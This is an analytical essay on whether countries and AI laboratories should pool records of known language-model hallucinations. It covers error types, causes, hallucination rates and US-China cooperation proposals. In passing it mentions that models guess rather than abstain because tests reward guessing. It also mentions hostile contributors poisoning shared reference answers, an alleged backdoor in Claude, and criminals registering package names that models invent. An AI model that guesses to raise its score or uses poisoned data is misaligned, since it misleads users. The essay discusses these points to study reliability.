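# Shared Datasets of Known Hallucinations as a Tool for International Cooperation on AI Reliability

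## What a known hallucination is, and what a shared dataset of them would hold

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, sometimes state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones. Researchers call these outputs hallucinations. Under the proposal discussed here, countries and AI laboratories would pool documented examples, with enough detail for others to rerun them, so that everyone could measure, compare and improve their systems against the same known failures. No text seems to set out this proposal in full. The closest ones either name hallucinations as a risk that rival powers could discuss, or call for clearing houses where people report flaws in AI models.

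Whether the idea is any good depends heavily on what exactly goes into the collection, and that is less obvious than it sounds.

### Two kinds of error

Here, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was working from. If someone asks where the latest Summer Olympics took place and the model answers "Cape Town", it has made a factual error, a statement that conflicts with facts about the world. If a user pastes in a document in which the 2024 Games took place on Mars, asks what the document says, and gets the answer "Paris", the model has made a faithfulness error, even though the Games did take place there. A faithfulness error is a statement that conflicts with, or adds to, a text the model had to use. Both examples come from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark built largely at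 Meta.

Bang and colleagues would object to this definition. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the user's input. On their view, a model whose training data ends in September 2023, and which names Tokyo as the latest host city, gets a fact wrong without hallucinating. The distinction has some merit, since an out-of-date model and a model that makes things up need different remedies. But a contributor to a shared collection can seldom see what went into somebody else's training data. Even Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), who favor the narrower definition, concede in *HalluHard* that consistency with training data is difficult to test in practice. A pool could apply the broader definition, because anyone can check a statement against the world or against the source document.

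### Why models produce them

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns the statistical patterns of an enormous body of text. It becomes good at producing plausible text, and plausible text is often false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give this thought a precise form. Picture an exam with one kind of question: is this statement valid? Half the items are true statements from the training data and half are random errors. Any language model can sit the exam, because one can count a "yes" wherever the model gives a statement more than a certain threshold probability. The researchers then prove that

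err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, err_iiv is its failure rate on the "is it valid" exam, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. Roughly, a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones at twice its failure rate on the exam.

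If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, there is no pattern to learn, so the failure rate on the exam approaches one half. Each right date has 364 wrong ones, so the term |V|/|E| is tiny if we leave aside answers like "I don't know", and the bound is close to 1. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The link between one-off facts and hallucination goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which used the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate the share never seen. Models make few errors on capital cities, which the training text mentions many times.

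These are stylised results about models before their later training, but people do find the pattern they predict. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that hallucination concentrates on concepts that are rare in training data, and adds that medicine and law contain many such concepts.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, that is, to decline a question or admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does so only imperfectly because the usual tests give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so a guess can only help the score. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

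Studies disagree about whether models respond to invented things much as they do to obscure real ones, which affects what a shared dataset should contain. Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items, perhaps because obscure real things appear in the training data just often enough to prompt a guess. *PhantomBench* reports that behaviour on non-existent concepts closely tracks behaviour on rare ones. If Fan and colleagues are right, invented test questions, which are easy to write, cannot fully replace records of actual errors about obscure real things.

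### One record, field by field

An error record documents a single hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, gives a nearly complete example on its first page. The researchers asked a model for the lead author's birthday.

| Field | Entry | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." | Rerunning the case |
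| Output | "03-07", "15-06", "01-01" | Confirming that the model erred |
| Model version | DeepSeek-V3, through the DeepSeek app, 11 May 2025 | Telling whether a later version still errs |
| Sampling settings | Not stated | Explaining why a rerun comes out differently |
| Tools available | Not stated | Separating faulty recall from faulty search |
| Language | English | Checking whether the error is peculiar to one language |
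| Reference answer | A date in autumn | Scoring any answer |
| Evidence | The word of the man himself | Settling a dispute over the reference answer |
| Severity | Not stated; presumably low | Putting dangerous errors ahead of trivial ones |
| Repeat runs | Three, all wrong | Telling a habit from a fluke |

Even this carefully reported case is incomplete. The reference answer, which curators treat as correct, is only a season. That is enough to refute 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but not to mark "12-10" right or wrong, so the record can be used to show an old error but not to score a new answer. People might understandably not want their dates of birth published, and a large collection would have the same problem with every question about a private person.

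The field for tools is also blank. The researchers note that none of the three models searched the web for a companion question, about the title of Kalai's dissertation, but for the birthday they give only the app and the date. If the app had searched and found a wrong page, the fault would lie in the search or the page, and trying to repair the model's memory would be wasted effort.

Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word. For current models, they should also include how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Fan and colleagues found that temperature made little difference to overall hallucination rates, but reasoning effort made a large one. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of the claims they checked on legal questions, compared with 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. A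 record that lists only "GPT-5.2" could therefore refer to any of several rather different systems.

The prompt behind a hallucination can also include earlier turns of the conversation. In the multi-turn conversations that Fan and colleagues ran, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. When an error carries over this way, a contributor who copies only the last question leaves out part of the cause.

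Repeat runs matter because models often give a different answer each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on measuring model uncertainty, describes incompatible answers to the same question as a mark of confabulation, where the model answers without the knowledge to support its answer. Kalai's three birthdays fit that description. But three runs are too few for most purposes. If a model errs on a prompt in 30% of runs, the chance of three clean runs in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so a developer who sees no error in three runs has learned very little. The chance of seeing no error falls below 5% only at nine runs.

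The evidence field takes the most work to fill in. To check their automatic judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates extract and label about 120 claims from ten model responses about research papers. This took around ten hours, because the two had to understand the papers first. They agreed on 93.5% of the judgements about whether a cited work existed as described and 92.5% of those about whether it supported the claim, so even careful people with the source open sometimes disagree.

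### A catalogue, a benchmark and an incident database

A pooled catalogue collects error records, and only error records, from several laboratories, institutes or countries. The birthday record could be included largely unchanged, even with its gaps.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. To turn the birthday record into a benchmark question, a curator would drop DeepSeek's three answers, keep the prompt, obtain the full date and decide how to score a model that abstains. The curator would also want to add many more birthdays, including some that models get right, and keep part of the set secret. Published questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data, and the model then scores well without being more reliable, a problem researchers call contamination. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that ranks models, launched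 its AA-Omniscience test of factual recall, it published 600 questions, a tenth of the set. A catalogue needs more openness, because contributors can only learn from records they can read.

An incident database collects reports of harm, or near harm, from AI systems in use. A wrong birthday in a research paper hurts nobody, so it does not belong there. It would belong if a clerk had copied "15-06" onto an insurance form and the insurer had refused a claim because of it, but the entry would mostly concern the clerk, the insurer and the money. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, mentions a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, with legal consequences for the airline. A regulator counting losses to passengers needs the incident report, while an engineer who wants to know whether a new model would make the same mistake needs an error record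 containing the customer's question, the chatbot's reply and the fare policy.

People claim, or could claim, five uses for a pooled catalogue:

- Checking that an old error has not returned. After each update a developer reruns the stored prompts, much as software engineers rerun tests for bugs they have already fixed. This is the most modest use and asks least of the records, provided that someone has filled in the settings and the number of runs.
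- Comparing models by running all of them on the same prompts. The catalogue by itself cannot do this. It holds failures and no successes, so the number of records against a model says nothing about how often that model errs.
- Training error detectors, programs that flag doubtful statements in a model's output. They need labelled examples, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an undated survey of 81 datasets, treats supplying them as a main purpose of such collections.
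- Repairing models, by training them on the corrected answers. This is shakier than it sounds. Bang and colleagues point to earlier work in which teaching a model new facts through further training encouraged it to hallucinate.
- Warning users. A list of software packages that do not exist, but that models keep recommending, is of obvious interest to a programmer about to install one.

### How common hallucinations are in 2026

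AI models hallucinate often enough on hard questions that nobody should rely on an unchecked answer. Fan and colleagues published hallucination rates in February 2026. Their test starts with 950 questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, continues each conversation for two more turns and, outside programming, requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then looks up the sources. Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. With search, the rates were 30.2% and 38.2%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so these rates may well be out of date.

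Search helped unevenly. On questions about research papers, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share not supported by the cited source from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, the share of unsupported claims was still 51.6% with search. Models with search mostly cite papers that exist but misreport their contents. On legal questions, search did not help GPT-5.2 (33.5% without, 35.6% with).

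Other measurements from the same year are very different. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the software packages they mentioned did not exist. The best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

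Hallucination rates can't be compared directly when they count different things, so the figures for Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 4.5 don't show that the first is fifteen times as reliable. Fan and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a rate of 65.6%, while *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), which tests models on analysing databases, gives it 4.08%. Fan and colleagues counted claims about specialised subjects that failed a check against a cited source, so a true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. *Hunt Instead of Wait* counted findings that were true but that the model could not have derived from the data it was given. Because both counts can include true statements, neither rate is the chance that a given sentence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is false.

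The choice of denominator distorts hallucination rates as much as the subject matter does. Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by all its responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. A model that gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 72 would have a rate of 8 out of 80, or 10%. A model that gets 90 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5 would make fewer false statements but have a rate of 5 out of 10, or 50%. The rate is a reasonable measure of what a model does when it does not know the answer, but a poor guide to how often a user will read something false. On the test's previous version, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. To score that low, the model must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it failed to get right.

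In the package counts, GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst of the five models per package mentioned but best per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts. Even scores from two versions of the same test may not be comparable. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' overall scores fell, though the models had not changed.

The same problem prevents reviewers from averaging the published rates. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review of 21 sources, did not combine their figures because the sources differed in their models, outcome measures and definitions of hallucination.

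## The case for pooling known errors across countries and laboratories

Nobody seems to have set out the full proposal in English or Chinese, so the case for it has to be drawn from arguments for similar ideas. These come mostly from researchers in Beijing, Washington and Oxford who want China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety. Their combined argument is roughly that every developer has a use for the records because every developer's models hallucinate, that unreliable systems in one country don't make its rivals safer, and that a record of a chatbot getting a fact wrong contains little that anyone needs to keep secret.

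Each of these claims has some merit, but they are most convincing for different errors. The claim about safety is strongest for military and industrial systems, and the claim about secrecy is strongest for chatbots that answer trivia.

### Every developer has the problem

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. Two modes of OpenAI's GPT-5 came first and second, with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus models close behind. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro led the Chinese models, but Jiang and colleagues still saw a significant gap between it and the best in the world, even though the tests were in Chinese. These models are now out of date, and so is the ranking. But the models as a group also departed from a supplied text less often than they got facts wrong, and the rates that Fan and colleagues published in 2026 suggest that newer American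 models still make both kinds of error.

A shared problem does not by itself justify pooling known errors, because each laboratory can fix its own models. OpenAI, for example, can repair ChatGPT without help from Beijing.

Sun (2026) goes further in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, arguing that no single country can deal with the problem effectively. Sun is a fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy, a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The article lists hallucinations among the technical risks that China and the United States share, along with loss of control over advanced systems and the difficulty of understanding how large models work. Sun wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and to develop risk classifications and assessment methods that many other countries could also accept.

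But Sun gives no argument specific to hallucinations, which fit the claim less well than other items in the same passage, such as biological weapons. An engineered virus crosses borders by itself, whereas a hallucinated court case mostly hurts the lawyer who relied on it and the lawyer's client.

A better reason to pool is the cost of the work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, discuss why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology in the past. One reason is that some projects cost more than any one country can manage, as with the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor. (ITER, they note, is nine years behind schedule, so pooling is no guarantee of efficiency.)

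Checking claims for hallucinations is slow. At the pace of the two postgraduates who worked for Fan and colleagues, 10,000 claims would take over 800 hours. A large laboratory can afford that, but it cannot easily hire people who know every language, legal system and local history that its users ask about. For this reason, Bucknall and colleagues think that global cooperation could be especially useful for testing models in many languages. A laboratory in San Francisco may have nobody who can tell whether a model has named the right county court in Gansu, and a laboratory in Hangzhou may have the same problem with courts in Ohio.

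Each country could also supply evidence about itself. Dong Ting, who contributed a chapter to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), suggests that countries put their authoritative records and primary documents on the open internet in machine-readable form. Dong, who is writing about disinformation, hopes this will give language models credible sources for questions about US-China relations. The same documents would help fill in the evidence field of an error record. They would help more with facts such as court addresses than with politically sensitive matters, where one government may dispute the other's authoritative records.

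The case for pooling known errors assumes that a prompt on which one model fails is worth trying on another. If models fail in unrelated ways, a laboratory that receives 10,000 records from other countries will mostly get questions its own model can already answer.

### Why help a rival get its facts right?

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both sides saw that they would benefit from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Castro (2025), in the *China Daily* column *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, applies the logic of Cold War cooperation to AI, arguing that everyone has an interest in preventing accidents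 that would harm everyone.

A hallucination could harm everyone if it led one country to retaliate against another. A text from CISS at Tsinghua lists "model hallucination" among the causes of failures that people may no longer be able to tell apart from deliberate acts, so that a malfunction looks like a coordinated attack. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how this could happen. One side's system issues an erroneous warning or misclassifies something, the other side reads the result as hostile, and neither government has the time or information to find out what happened before someone retaliates.

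Suppose a Chinese commander uses a language model to summarise radar reports, and the summary mentions a second aircraft that appears in none of them. This is a faithfulness error, and the United States has good reason to hope it never happens.

This is a good argument about systems that warn, aim or control, but it doesn't extend as well to consumer chatbots, because companies also sell reliability. If Alibaba's assistant stopped inventing citations, its American competitors would probably lose some customers. Users in both countries would be better off, but the claim that no country gains from another's unreliable systems is too strong where the systems compete for business.

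Open models weaken this objection somewhat. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in the Brookings Institution article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that almost all of China's models are open source, and that China wants to embed them in technical infrastructure at home and abroad. A hospital in Kenya or a start-up in Texas may build on such a model without any Chinese company knowing. If the model then invents a drug interaction, it could harm patients outside China. The United States therefore has some interest in the accuracy of Chinese chatbots even when no crisis is in sight, although American companies competing for the same customers may not share that interest.

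### What people have offered to exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander come closer than most to proposing cooperation on hallucinations by name. In July 2026, two months after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open talks on AI between their governments, they suggested that the talks begin with a short list of risks that both sides can treat as technical problems. The list includes offensive cyber operations, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and "reliability challenges such as hallucinations, defective code, and mistaken recommendations".

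However, MacCarthy and Schonander limit these to failures that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. That would exclude an invented birthday and most of the errors that researchers have measured. They also have in mind that the two sides would exchange testing protocols, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and measures that reduce the risks, rather than a pool of records. A Chinese expert might learn how an American laboratory tests for invented citations without seeing any examples of them.

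Hallucinations are a recent addition to the two writers' list. Their earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published that May, concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks and does not mention hallucinations. It does endorse a call by their Brookings colleague Kyle Chan for the two governments to share "limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents", and it cites Cold War exchanges of data on missile systems as a precedent. Neither article proposes a hallucination pool, an idea that would combine the data sharing in the May article with the concern about hallucinations in the July one.

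Their July framework would need some adjustment to accommodate a pool. Following Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, they want "parallel" action, in which neither side makes its actions conditional on the other's. A pool normally depends on reciprocity, since a laboratory that contributes 5,000 records and receives none gets a poor deal.

One solution is for each country to publish records of its own models' errors in a common format, whether or not the other does the same. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination rather than collaboration, because the parties pursue a common goal independently instead of jointly. It would be a less impressive institution than a joint catalogue, but easier to start, and either side could stop without breaking a promise.

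MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep China's access to American models off the agenda, but Chinese researchers can't verify records of errors made by models they can't use. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model, and as of July 2026 the American government still limited Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. A researcher in Beijing who received a record of a Mythos 5 hallucination could try the prompt on Chinese models but would have to trust that Mythos 5 had made the error, whereas a researcher in Washington could check a record about an open Chinese model by downloading the model.

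Castro seems to have come closer than anyone else to proposing pooled data. He wants the two countries to begin with "shared incident tracking and vulnerability reporting", document cases in which a system violates safety expectations, and share them through technical research channels. Researchers could then "compare data on failure modes" and see where they need new tests. Hallucination is a failure mode, so a generous reader could take this to include a catalogue of error records. But Castro's own example is a system that produces malicious code, and he asks for a record of incidents.

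Xiao, deputy director of CISS, follows the International AI Safety Report in dividing the risks of advanced AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. Hallucinations would presumably fall under malfunction, where Xiao sees room for the two countries to converge on evaluation methods, incident reporting and risk classification, and suggests that a joint technical working group meet regularly. Xiao does not mention hallucinations or suggest pooling data about errors. Xiao describes misuse, rather than malfunction, as "perhaps most promising" for quick progress, and says systemic risks, such as effects on children and employment, may be the easiest politically.

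*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sketches a provisional idea for a light but formal mechanism through which the two governments would notify each other of incidents and share information about them. This would serve a different purpose again. It could help an official who needs to know the same day whether something was an accident, but an engineer who wants to test next month's model needs something else.

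### What the records would reveal

Bucknall and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, set out four risks that a country runs when it cooperates with a rival on AI safety, and consider how far each affects four areas of research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation. Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power was used to train one. Protocols are agreed procedures and best practices. They judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on infrastructure and evaluation than on these two areas, but they do not advise against it.

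A pooled catalogue belongs mostly to evaluation, so the overall rating for that area seems to count against it. Part of the work would fall under protocols, though, where Bucknall and colleagues include a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules about which information to share with whom. A common format for error records is similar. Within evaluation, the details are also more favorable to a catalogue than the overall rating is.

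The researchers supported these judgements with examples but did not measure the risks. They deliberately left the specific benefits of cooperation in each area for others to study. Their paper can support the claim that a catalogue would be fairly safe to share, but not that anyone would learn much from it.

Cooperation on safety research might make everyone's models more powerful, including in ways that a government would rather keep to itself. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperation on evaluation is unlikely to do this directly, because testing a model does not improve it, though developers may work harder on whatever a difficult test measures. But people would also use a catalogue of known hallucinations to train error detectors and try to repair models. If the catalogue worked, it would advance capabilities, because a model that makes fewer false statements is a better model by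 almost anyone's standards.

A complete error record contains the model's wrong answer, the correct answer and evidence that the correct answer is correct. This is welcome for most subjects, but dangerous where the correct answer is itself dangerous. If a model garbled one step in a procedure for growing a pathogen, for example, the record would supply the correct step and the evidence for it. Contributors would have to leave such subjects out altogether.

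A country in the lead may also fear that its rival will gain more than it does. Bucknall and colleagues write that in evaluation this risk comes mainly from sharing elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting the best performance out of a model. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a prompt that improved results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have it built into their standing instructions. A rival would not learn such a technique from a question about somebody's birthday. It might learn one from the fields for settings and tools, if they included a company's standing instructions to the model. The company could leave those instructions out, but then others could not rerun the record properly.

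As for the records themselves, a swap between a strong laboratory and a weak one is more even than it looks. Say that each tests its own model on N prompts, drawn from the same kinds of questions, and hands over every failure. The number of records that the weak laboratory receives and fails on is, on average,

N × P(both models fail)

and the number that the strong laboratory receives and fails on is the same. With 1,000 prompts each, a model that fails 5% of the time and a model that fails 20% of the time would produce 50 and 200 records. If both models fail on 2.5% of prompts, about 25 of the 50 records trip up the weak model, and about 25 of the 200 trip up the strong one. The strong laboratory has more sifting to do, but it learns of just as many new failures. The equality breaks down if one side tests less, asks easier questions or keeps its worst failures to itself.

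The catalogue would also be poor material for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, because it would be a collection of the better model's mistakes. Xiao describes a heated argument in Washington over whether Chinese companies have distilled leading American models.

Bucknall and colleagues are most encouraging on the problem of secrecy. Cooperation on safety can expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. For instance, if two countries test whether a model can mount cyberattacks, they may have to reveal information about their own defences or methods. The researchers give two examples of evaluations that avoid this problem, tests of a model's tendency to produce false content and tests for biased content, and suggest that rivals concentrate on such subjects.

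That is probably right about questions that testers write, but less clearly so about errors that turn up in use. Nobody can check a faithfulness error without the document that the model misreported, which may be a patient's file or a draft contract.

The failures that MacCarthy and Schonander worry about are even harder to share. If an electricity company's assistant gives the wrong list of substations that are out of service, a full error record describes part of the grid and shows where the operator relies on AI. The Chinese commander's radar reports would be harder still to share. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing about military AI in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, suggests only that the two countries might someday share some testing and validation practices to a limited extent. A country is thus least likely to share the errors that give rivals the strongest reason to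 care about its systems.

Technology might help a little. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure environments in which one party can evaluate a model without exposing the test data. A Chinese developer could in principle learn how its model scored on confidential American records. But it could not read the records, and an engineer who knows only that a model failed 12 of 300 items has little information for fixing it.

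The remaining risk is deliberate harm. Bucknall and colleagues write that joint datasets seem to carry "limited risk", whereas joint testing exercises may require institutes to have privileged access to each other's systems and to the models under test. A contributor to a catalogue hands over text and gets no such access. But a hostile contributor could still do damage by submitting false reference answers in the hope that others would train their models on them.

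A contributor could also use a genuine record as an accusation. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude at work. An American laboratory that saw that entry would think carefully before supplying a list of its own model's faults.

Publishing the records would help catch false reference answers, since anyone could look them up and object. Bucknall and colleagues similarly recommend developing verification tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a hidden flaw. Publishing some records is risky, though. A list of software packages that models have invented would warn programmers, but a criminal could register one of the names, fill the package with malicious code and wait for a model to recommend it.

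## The case for fresh tests, or for cooperation on graver risks, instead

Someone could accept that known errors are fairly safe to share but still think pooling them is a poor use of effort. Researchers who study measurement may prefer to write new tests, because past errors do little to predict future ones. Security specialists may prefer that rival governments use their limited contact to discuss weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Both objections draw on work about other subjects, so applying them here takes some inference.

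### Why a list of mistakes is not a test

A catalogue of hallucinations records mistakes that somebody happened to notice. In a fresh test, the tester chooses the questions before seeing any answers, puts them to every model in the same form, and counts both right and wrong answers. The test can therefore estimate how often a model will err on new questions of the same kind, which a hospital wants to know before buying one.

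A catalogue of known hallucinations is by itself a very poor test of reliability, because a model that declined every question would repeat none of the recorded errors and would therefore pass.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, would instead like a benchmark that developers can run as often as they like before they submit a model for public scoring. Anyone should be able to inspect the questions, the code and the scores, and subject experts should help to build the benchmark from the start. Developers who lack a good practice test will practise on the scoring set. The paper gives the example of a 2015 image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models to the scoring set, more than all the other entrants combined.

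Their evidence about experts comes from 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis, which they put to GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long out of date. A political consultant helped write the voting questions and supplied the answers. For medicine, the researchers wrote the questions from public sources and brought in a physician only to answer them. An automatic evaluator then scored the experts' answers and the model's for signs of hallucination.

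The consultant did better than the model on voting, but the physician scored much worse than the model for hallucination on medicine, mainly because his score for density of factual claims was about three times as high. He also cited no sources, and when the researchers pressed him for one, he replied "med school".

Norman and colleagues conclude that hallucination scores lack validity unless experts take part early. Their case study involved one physician and one consultant, so it can't show much about when to hire experts. It better supports the narrower conclusion that scoring rules that reward citations will give doctors low scores, because doctors don't cite papers to their patients.

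Still, the worry applies to a catalogue, which by design brings experts in late. A user comes across an error about a drug dose, and a pharmacist then confirms it. The pharmacist never decides which questions about doses are worth asking.

Supporters of pooling can reply that experts don't know everything people will ask, or how models will go wrong. Norman and colleagues mention models that gave voters the wrong dates for early voting. When asked which links to click on an official website to find the date, a model described a series of pages that did not exist. An election lawyer might never think to test for that, but someone who found it in a catalogue could write 50 new questions like it, one for each state, and put them to every model.

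This is a good reply, but it makes the catalogue a source of ideas for tests, and a few hundred varied records might be enough for that.

The economic case is about equally strong for error records and fresh tests. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that expert time often costs several hundred dollars an hour, but argue that one team's use of an expert's answers doesn't leave less for others, and that the answers outlast any particular model. They also expect companies to supply too little open test data, since competitors could use it to improve their own models. These points apply equally to checked error records and benchmark questions. At $300 an hour, checking 10,000 claims at the pace of Fan and colleagues' postgraduates would cost about $250,000, a large expense for a university department but a very small one for OpenAI.

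They overstate how long expertise lasts, though. They call it "evergreen", but the right answer about early voting expires with the election.

### What a model learns from a missed fact

A catalogue that measures models badly might still help to improve them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) do not discuss error lists, but their paper *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives some reason to doubt that a catalogue would help much. They consider the simplest case, in which models without web search answer short factual questions that have clear answers. They argue that most of the progress there has come from encoding more facts in models, and much less from improving models' ability to distinguish facts they have encoded from those they have not. They conjecture that improving this ability is inherently difficult.

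Models can be quite good at estimating how often they are right, but that doesn't ensure their confidence can be used to find the wrong answers. A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 60% confidence, 60% are correct. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in finding the wrong answers because it is the same for all of them.

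The model lacks discrimination, which researchers often measure with a score called AUROC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, scores on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

They then simulated a model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Abstaining when unsure could bring its errors down to 5%, but the model would lose 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would go from 75 right and 25 wrong to 36 right and at most five wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above. These results are simulated, but they may explain why companies let their models guess.

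Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because the usual tests give no credit for abstaining. Better scoring rules would encourage models to abstain more, but if Yona and colleagues are right, the models would then withhold a great many true answers along with the false ones.

Each factual error record in a shared pool identifies one fact that one model got wrong. Training a model on the correct answer may teach it that fact, but it won't make the model better at noticing when it doesn't know another, such as an obscure person's birthday.

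The developer could instead train the model to answer the recorded questions with "I don't know." Yona and colleagues warn against such fixed labels because a model's knowledge changes during training. A model that learns a fact and is then trained to say it doesn't know that fact will misreport its own knowledge. DeepSeek-V3's failure in May 2025 to give Kalai's birthday correctly is therefore weak evidence about what a model released in late 2026 should say it doesn't know.

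Supporters can reasonably answer that if models have improved mostly by learning more facts, a list of facts they lack, with the correct answers, seems worth having. Yona and colleagues themselves say that only more knowledge will help with confident errors, which they call "honest mistakes".

A good record of hallucinations could help distinguish guesses from learned errors. DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for the same person, which suggests that it was guessing and should have said so. If it had given the same wrong date nine times, it would more likely have learned something false, and the natural remedy would be to supply the correct date.

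There are far more obscure facts than anyone could catalogue, so 10,000 corrections would make little difference unless each one also helped with errors that nobody had recorded.

The argument also covers only some hallucinations. Yona and colleagues set aside faithfulness errors, such as when a model finds a real paper through web search but misreports it, as the models that Fan and colleagues tested often did. Missing facts do not cause these errors, so the work on missing facts gives little reason to expect records of such errors to be either more or less useful than records of wrong birthdays.

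### An hour in Shenzhen

People who work on security can grant that hallucinations matter and still object that governments have little time to discuss them. After talks in May 2024, American and Chinese officials did not formally discuss AI risks for two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The 2024 talks led to an agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, four months after agreeing to restart talks, Trump and Xi settled on what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

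Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for an hour. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump brought up Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and American farmers in his opening remarks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) adds Taiwan, drugs and online fraud, along with a call from Xi to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. It is hard to argue that they should have discussed invented citations instead of military AI.

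Washington's stated aim for the talks is also narrow. In May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). American officials worried that criminals or terrorists would use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt the financial system, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that after the September summit, Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as possible subjects.

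A catalogue of hallucinations does nothing to keep a model away from terrorists. If they get hold of one, any work that has made it more accurate will presumably make it more useful to them.

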